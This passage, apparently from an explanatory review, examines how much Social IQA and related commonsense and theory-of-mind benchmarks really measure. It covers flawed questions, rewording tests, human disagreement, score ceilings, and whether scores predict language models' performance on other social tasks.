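(0.51 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 27%

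If it did better than guessing on the rest, the share must be smaller. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-4. These limits would be too low if some gold answers were so odd that a sensible reader would do worse than guessing. Even so, they make it unlikely that memorisation explains most of a 92% score on the kept questions.

Mousavi and colleagues also write that o1's 92% surpasses human accuracy. The two figures aren't comparable, because the human score of 87% comes from a sample of the original questions, flaws included. People would presumably do better on the cleaned set too. In Palta and colleagues' study, people matched the gold answer on 94.4% of the unproblematic questions. If people did equally well on the 1,378 kept questions, an overall score of 87% would mean they got 69% of the flagged ones right, close to the 71.2% in Palta and colleagues' problematic group.

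By this estimate, o1 was slightly behind people on sound questions and far behind them on flawed ones. The gap on sound questions may not be real, since a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. The gap on flawed questions may exist because people make sense of a bad question, such as the one about Jesse's haircut, in much the same way as the original voters did.

### Five rewordings of each question

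For their rewording test, Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write five new versions of each of the 1,378 kept questions, then ran all five models on the resulting 6,890 items. The 2025 preprint charts the scores and describes the variation as considerable, but its text doesn't give the size of the changes in points. The abstract of the 2026 version, published in a conference collection, describes performance as "highly sensitive" to phrasing. The researchers conclude from this that the scores reflect a fragile reliance on particular words rather than reasoning.

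That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the swings. Suppose a rewording changes whether a model is right on 10% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. Over 1,378 questions, its score would usually move by less than two points. Swings of that size would show that some answers are unstable, but not that the model depends on the original wording for its high score. A consistent drop of ten points would be much stronger evidence that it does.

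Results on another test suggest that a large drop is possible. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with synonyms, which substantially lowered average accuracy. But exam questions contain technical terms that are hard to replace without changing the meaning, so everyday stories may be less affected.

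Rewording is also a problem for Social IQA, because the right answer often depends on a small detail of the question. In the item about Jesse and Addison's dog, the question is what Jesse needs to do beforehand, and the right answer is to get a key. If a rewording drops "beforehand", walking the dog becomes a better answer. A model that switches to it has understood the new question correctly but loses a point.

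Mousavi and colleagues checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand. If 4% of all rewordings changed the right answer, o1's score could fall by almost four points for that reason alone. The researchers also acknowledge that using a single model to write the rewordings may limit how well the findings generalise.

By default, o1's answers include some random variation, whereas the researchers set the other four models to give their most probable answer every time. o1 might therefore answer the same question differently even when the wording is unchanged. To separate this variation from the effect of rewording, the researchers would have to run the original questions several times and measure how much the score changed.

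*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Sociodemographically-Conditioned Paraphrasing* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) extended Social IQA with paraphrases that imitate the language of different social groups. This kind of rewording comes closer to the variety of language in actual use, and a model that understands a situation should recognise it in any of these styles. But such paraphrases need at least as much checking as other rewordings, since a change of style can also change how strong a feeling seems or how polite a request is.

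### How far do people agree about common sense?

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, doubt that every good question has one right answer, an assumption that would justify flagging and removing questions. People disagree with Social IQA's gold answers on at least a tenth of the questions, and the researchers point out that those people aren't necessarily wrong, because the gold answers are only other people's judgements.

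They measured such disagreement on two other tests. One was ComVE, which includes pairs of simple sentences like "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". They showed crowd workers 2,000 of these sentences one at a time and collected five judgements on whether each was plausible. All five people agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and the vote was three to two on the other 254, about one in eight.

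The researchers then gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group and scored its answers against two sets of labels.

| Agreement among the five people | Accuracy by the new majority | Accuracy by the test's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 70% | 76% |

The choice of labels changed the score by six points on the most disputed sentences. It would have little effect on the whole test, because those sentences are a minority and the differences go in opposite directions. When the three groups are weighted by size, ChatGPT scores about 90% with either set of labels. Disagreement over labels can therefore make a comparison on difficult items unreliable even when the overall score looks stable.

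For the other test, which asks about situations such as a camping trip or a dental appointment, six people answered the same questions. Kejriwal and colleagues separated two sources of disagreement, following the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise arises because some people say yes more readily than others:

level noise = standard deviation of the raters' average answers

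Pattern noise arises because people disagree about particular questions. In seven of the test's eight parts, level noise accounted for less than 4% of the unwanted variation by the researchers' formula. On ComVE, removing workers who had judged only a few sentences lowered the level noise but hardly changed the total. Choosing workers more strictly would therefore probably not have removed most of the disagreement.

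A much larger survey suggests that disagreement about common sense is normal. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used answers from 2,046 people about 4,407 statements, with an average of 23 people per statement. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would.

The researchers combined the two answers into a score for each statement. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree. The consensus is the lead of the majority, (19 − 3) / 22, or 73%. The awareness is the share who predicted the majority correctly, 21 / 22, or 95%. The score is the square root of their product:

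√(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83

Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the people in half and compared the scores each half gave the statements. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The best of 35 language models reached a correlation of 0.43 with the whole group's scores.

The 0.60 somewhat exaggerates how much people differ. Each half contained only about 11 or 12 people per statement, so chance made the two sets of scores less alike. A standard correction for doubling the number of raters, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives

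2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

The models' shortfall is therefore larger than a comparison of 0.43 with 0.60 suggests.

Many of the statements are also unlike anything in Social IQA. They include sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people accepted. Each Social IQA question describes a particular situation and offers three answers, which leaves less room for disagreement. But people in the survey agreed less about the social world than about the physical one, and that pattern probably carries over to Social IQA.

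Palta and colleagues found a similar difference. Their plausibility ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 on Social IQA and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA, which tests general knowledge of everyday things. Alpha measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A test of motives and feelings probably can't reach as much agreement as a test about objects, however carefully people write it.

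### The highest meaningful score

Suppose a share *f* of the questions is flawed. A perfect reader of social situations would get all the other questions right, but would match the gold answer on only a share *g* of the flawed ones. The highest score that understanding could produce is then

highest meaningful score = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *g*

If all 576 flagged questions are flawed, *f* is 0.295. The limit is 80% if the perfect reader can only guess on them, 86% if the reader does as well as o1 did (51%), and 91% if the reader does as well as people did on Palta and colleagues' problematic questions (71%). These figures assume that everybody would agree on the remaining questions. If human agreement on those is 94%, the 91% limit falls to 88%.

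Direct measurements point to the same range. People scored 84% and 87% in 2019, and the new majority votes in 2024 matched the gold answer slightly more than 87% of the time. The highest meaningful score on Social IQA is probably between 85% and 90%. A model could score higher by memorising answers or learning the original voters' preferences from the training questions, so a score of 95% on the full set would be a reason to check for these causes rather than evidence of unusually good social judgement.

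This limit also makes small differences between strong models hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1 on the full set but two points lower on the questions the reviewers kept, so its lead came entirely from questions they considered flawed. Hy4 flash base and UNICORN were trained differently, but their scores of 80.1% and 83.2% are close enough to the limit that flawed questions could also explain much of the difference between them.

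The cleaned set has a higher limit, but o1, a model from 2024, already scored close to it. The cleaned set is probably also of little use for distinguishing the stronger models released since then.

None of these audits covered the Story Cloze Test. The highest score a system could reach on it is probably much closer to 100%, because its makers had raters judge each ending separately, much as Palta and colleagues did, and kept only the items with unanimous ratings. Ash's question would have failed this check, since most people found all the answers at least plausible. An error on Story Cloze is therefore more likely than an error on Social IQA to come from a flaw in the system rather than in the question. An audit like Mousavi and colleagues' could still find some doubtful items, and it would be worth checking whether strong models' remaining errors are concentrated there.

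### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Removing every disputed question would leave a cleaner test but also remove many situations in which people reasonably differ. In *Every Answer Matters*, Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these differences instead. They asked people to supply missing details of everyday scenes, such as where or why someone is putting cheese on a pizza. They collected 100 answers to each of 101 questions and grouped answers that meant nearly the same thing. The share of answers in each group formed the human distribution, *P*.

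A model also answers each question many times, and its answers go into the same groups to form a second distribution, *Q*. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [ *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ]

The sum runs over all the groups *x*. It is 0 if the model gives each kind of answer exactly as often as people do, and it grows when the model rarely gives answers that many people give.

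Suppose 50 of 100 people answer Ash's question with "proud", 30 with "relieved" and 20 with "accomplished". One model, asked 100 times, gives these answers 45, 35 and 20 times. Another answers "proud" every time. Both would choose "proud" in a multiple-choice test and get the same mark, but their divergence from the people's answers differs. Cheng and colleagues add one dummy answer to every group to avoid dividing by zero. With that adjustment, the divergence is 0.006 for the first model and 1.32 for the second.

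On the real test questions, answers from 30 additional people had a divergence of 0.06 from the original group's answers. The divergence was much larger for the models, at 0.66 for GPT-4 without examples and 0.67 for GPT-3.5.

It is less clear that these models lacked the relevant knowledge. A person normally gives one answer, so the spread in human answers comes from asking many people. A model may have learned that relief is a common reaction and still say "proud" each time because that is the most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the training that turns models into assistants pushes them towards a single answer. Asking a model to estimate how many people out of 100 would give each answer might be a fairer test of its knowledge of people's reactions.

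The method is also expensive. Cheng and colleagues paid 15 cents per answer. At that rate, collecting 100 answers to each of the 1,954 Social IQA development questions would cost about $29,300.

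## 2025 and 2026: whether the scores predict performance elsewhere

A company that hires typists might give applicants a five-minute typing test. To find out whether the test is useful, it could hire people with a range of scores and count the pages each types in a month. If the higher scorers type more pages, the test has criterion validity. Checking the test for misprints would not show whether it predicts output.

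The company should also check whether the typing test adds anything to what it already knows about the applicants. If their spelling scores predict their output just as well, the typing test may only be measuring general skill at office work.

Gevers and Daelemans asked both questions about Social IQA in August 2026, with language models in place of the applicants.

### 23 models and eight tasks

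They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and the older OPT and Pythia. They ran each model on the original and revised versions of Social IQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA. The revised Social IQA was the set that Mousavi and colleagues had cleaned.

Three control tests measured general ability. They covered grammar (BLiMP); algebra, logic and college mathematics (parts of MMLU-Redux); and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Eight further tasks provided the results that the commonsense scores were supposed to predict.

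| Task | What the model has to work out | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CEI | How a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 |
| False Beliefs | Where a person wrongly thinks an object is | about 192 |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies, as "some" implies "not all" | about 121 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
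| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 |
| TRIP | Whether the physical events in a story are possible | about 100 |

To compare a test with a task, Gevers and Daelemans ranked the models on each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [ *n*(*n*² − 1) ]

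Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on Social IQA and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another task. Four of them differ by one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences, Σ*d*², is 4, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

### How well Social IQA predicted the tasks

Social IQA's average correlation with the eight tasks was 0.28. A model's rank on a task differed from its Social IQA rank by 6.3 places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the rankings had been unrelated. Choosing a model by its Social IQA score would therefore have been only a little better than choosing one at random.

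The correlations behind the average differed widely between tasks. Commonsense scores had significant positive correlations only with False Beliefs, TRIP and, less consistently, sarcasm. For Implicature, several correlations were significantly negative, meaning that models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse. Everyday knowledge is unlikely to make a model worse at understanding hints, so the more likely cause is how the task was labelled or scored.

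Cleaning Social IQA barely changed the average correlation, which was 0.279 with the original test and 0.282 with the cleaned one. This is not very surprising, because the cleaned test keeps 70% of the original questions. The models that Mousavi and colleagues tested also differed less on the flagged questions than on the others. Including such questions can narrow the gaps between models' scores without changing the models' ranking much.

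WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, was the only revision that clearly changed the rankings, and it made prediction worse. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

### Is it common sense or general ability?

To account for general ability, Gevers and Daelemans used each model's size, family and control scores to estimate its rank on a commonsense test and on each task. They then checked whether models that ranked above their estimate on the test also did so on the task.

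None of these partial correlations remained significant after correcting for testing many pairs at once. But with only 23 models and so many variables to hold constant, a partial correlation would have to be roughly 0.5 to reach significance even before that correction. Social IQA could therefore still be moderately linked to some of the tasks.

A second analysis tested prediction directly. The researchers fitted a formula to five of the families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. They measured success by

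*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A perfect prediction gives 1. A formula that does no better than guessing the average score for every model gives 0, and a worse one gives a negative value.

Adding commonsense scores to size and control scores raised the *R*² for predicting accuracy on False Beliefs from −0.28 to 0.48, and on TRIP from 0.04 to 0.45. Prediction of Presupposition was weaker but still better than guessing the average, while CEI and sarcasm remained unpredictable. For the other three tasks, adding commonsense scores helped on only one of the study's two measures of performance.

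So commonsense scores can help predict how an unfamiliar family of models will do on some tasks. But the formula combined all four commonsense tests into one score, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from Social IQA.

If Social IQA measures a specifically social skill, it should predict social tasks better than the other tests do. Gevers and Daelemans counted CEI, SARC7 and False Beliefs as social. Social IQA predicted these better than it predicted the remaining tasks, but it predicted them no better than the other commonsense tests did. False Beliefs may simply be easy to predict, since even the mathematics control predicted it. Across all pairs, tests correlated less with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains.

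### Reasons the link could be stronger or weaker

Some of the task sets are too small to rank models reliably. With 31 items, a model's CEI score has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, and random errors of that size push correlations towards zero.

The scoring method may also have hidden differences between models on Social IQA. Gevers and Daelemans used answer-likelihood scoring throughout because it treats every task alike and gives the same result each time. Borchmann had found that this method can give weaker and stronger models nearly the same score. If the stronger models in the 2026 study also had nearly equal scores, their ranking was partly due to chance. Using one method throughout can also inflate correlations, since a model that suits the method will score higher on both the test and the task.

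The newest of the 23 models date from 2024, and none was a leading commercial model. The study didn't include the Story Cloze Test, so it is still unknown whether scores on that test predict performance elsewhere.

### Right answers with faulty explanations

Another way to examine what a score reflects is to read the explanations that models write. In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had seven small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) reason step by step before answering commonsense questions. Three experts then marked the first error in each of 2,421 explanations. They agreed closely on a shared sample (kappa of 0.84).

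Between 14.7% and 24.0% of all answers, depending on the question set, were right but followed a faulty explanation. As a share of the right answers, the range is about 24% to 42%. Molfese and colleagues word this result inconsistently, and the lower range is easy to misread as a share of the right answers. Their results for automatic judges imply about 213 sound explanations among the 630 StrategyQA answers, which fits only if the published percentages refer to all answers.

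The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, QASC and StrategyQA. None came from Social IQA or the Story Cloze Test. The rate was highest for StrategyQA, which has only yes-or-no questions, so random guesses are right more often than on Social IQA.

Larger models generally had fewer such errors. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1-mini judge new explanations, counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning was sound. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the smallest Llama model's score from 47.6% to 27.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 75.7% to 72.8%. Llama 3.1 8B still lost 21 points on StrategyQA, so no single rate of faulty reasoning applies to all models or all tests.

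A faulty explanation also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model picks "squeeze into the elevator" for Tracy and explains that she was late for a meeting, though there is no meeting in the story. The model may have chosen correctly by luck, or it may have connected a small elevator with a lack of room and then explained its choice badly, as people often do.

The models in *ReTraceQA* wrote their explanations before answering, so the explanations could influence the answers. But the experts marked any error, including a false statement about an option the model would have rejected anyway.

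Training experiments also show that sound reasoning and accurate answers don't always go together. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained four models on different kinds of written reasoning. The models were least accurate after training on either correct reasoning generated by a program or deliberately incorrect reasoning. Reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model worked best for three of the four, although people in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026) rated R1's reasoning the hardest to interpret. These training experiments don't show how a model arrives at a particular answer, which researchers could investigate by correcting the error in an explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. A sound explanation needs the same check, since a model could choose an answer for its style and still write a convincing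 reason for it.

### Signs of a shared social ability

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) make a case for a more general ability in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They compared theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want or feel) with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) in 48 open models. They used 22 sets of questions for the first skill, including Social IQA, and 16 for the second.

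The models' average scores on the two skills had a correlation of 0.68. After the researchers controlled for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did. The 0.68 correlation is much higher than Social IQA's average of 0.28 in Gevers and Daelemans's study, although both teams used answer-likelihood scoring. One likely reason is that averaging over many sets of questions cancels out the peculiarities of each. Models may have a general social ability that Social IQA alone measures poorly.

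But the correlation could still reflect general ability, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the internals of 20 of the models. They gave each model pairs of story types that differ in whether they require reasoning about someone's mental state. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. In a comparison story, printed bus timetables are out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only Tom's story requires the model to work out what somebody believes.

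The researchers set to zero the units in the network whose activity differed most between the two types, up to 1% of the total. This lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, and by more than setting to zero the same number of units whose activity differed least. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall. The two skills therefore seem to depend partly on the same units, though the effect was clear for only some of the story types.

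Switching off these units also made the models worse at tracking objects as they move between containers. The shared ability may therefore have more to do with remembering where people and objects are than with understanding minds. This could help explain why Gevers and Daelemans found False Beliefs and TRIP the most predictable tasks, since both require a model to follow changes.

### Acting on what other people believe

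*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use such knowledge to act. A model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, it could let him see the clock there, send him away and then move it. The researchers also wrote an ordinary question-and-answer version of each task.

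The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. In the question version, a model passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 did worst at answering questions and best at acting. It was the only model to outperform the human participants, although they used a click-and-drag display rather than text commands. This is considerable progress from GPT-4, which scored only 59% on simpler questions about false beliefs. GPT-5 probably did not rely on memorised answers, because it had to plan a series of moves.

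The table also suggests that question-based tests can be a poor guide to how models act. The four models scored within eight points of each other on the questions, but their scores were up to 46 points apart when they had to act. GPT-5's mistakes on the questions also only weakly predicted where it would fail to act correctly. It failed on 27% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong and 18% of those whose questions it had got right.

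The tasks are still much simpler than real social life. The characters go wherever the model sends them and have no motives or feelings, the main subject of Social IQA.

### A week with a household robot

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which motives and feelings matter more. A model controls a simulated household robot through 750 short episodes, in which residents talk to it and react to what it does. In one, Theo asks the robot to keep a surprise wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. When Aria asks about it, the robot must keep the secret without lying. The model has no list of answers to choose from, and the right action often depends on something a resident said days earlier.

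OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 83.5% of the episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 82.0%, compared with 24.3% for the much older GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues also reversed the household's rules in 11 episodes, such as by having children served before their elders, so that a model relying on the usual custom would fail. Seven leading models had a combined 57 passes on these episodes under the original rules, and 56 of those were still passes after the reversal. A similar test would suit Karen's story, where a model should change its answer when the situation changes.

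The results also depend on the method of testing. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. When a judge model assessed only whether the robot had attempted a suitable response, GPT-4o's score rose to about 53% and GPT-6 Astra's to 89%, which reduced the gap between them from 59 points to 36. Better tools, memory and instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in three of the simulated households from 46% to 80%.

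The best models from six developers averaged 87% on remembering people's preferences and histories, but 66% on theory of mind, which required them to consider what each person knew. Kim and colleagues report no human score for comparison. Language models also wrote much of the dialogue, which may make the residents easier to understand than real people.

Results on other recent tests are mixed. In *PerSo* (2026), which uses replies from real attempts at persuasion, the best model scored 76%. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which is based on videos, GPT-4o recognised people's intentions 85% of the time but scored only 50% on questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The best model scored 62% on those questions, and people scored 88%.

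GPT-6 Astra's results are good evidence that a current model can use information about a social situation without a list of answers to choose from. They do not show that Social IQA would have identified it as the best model for the job, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Slater and colleagues reported Social IQA scores for the models they tested. Giving the same leading models both Social IQA and an interactive test would show whether Social IQA scores still predict which model handles people best.
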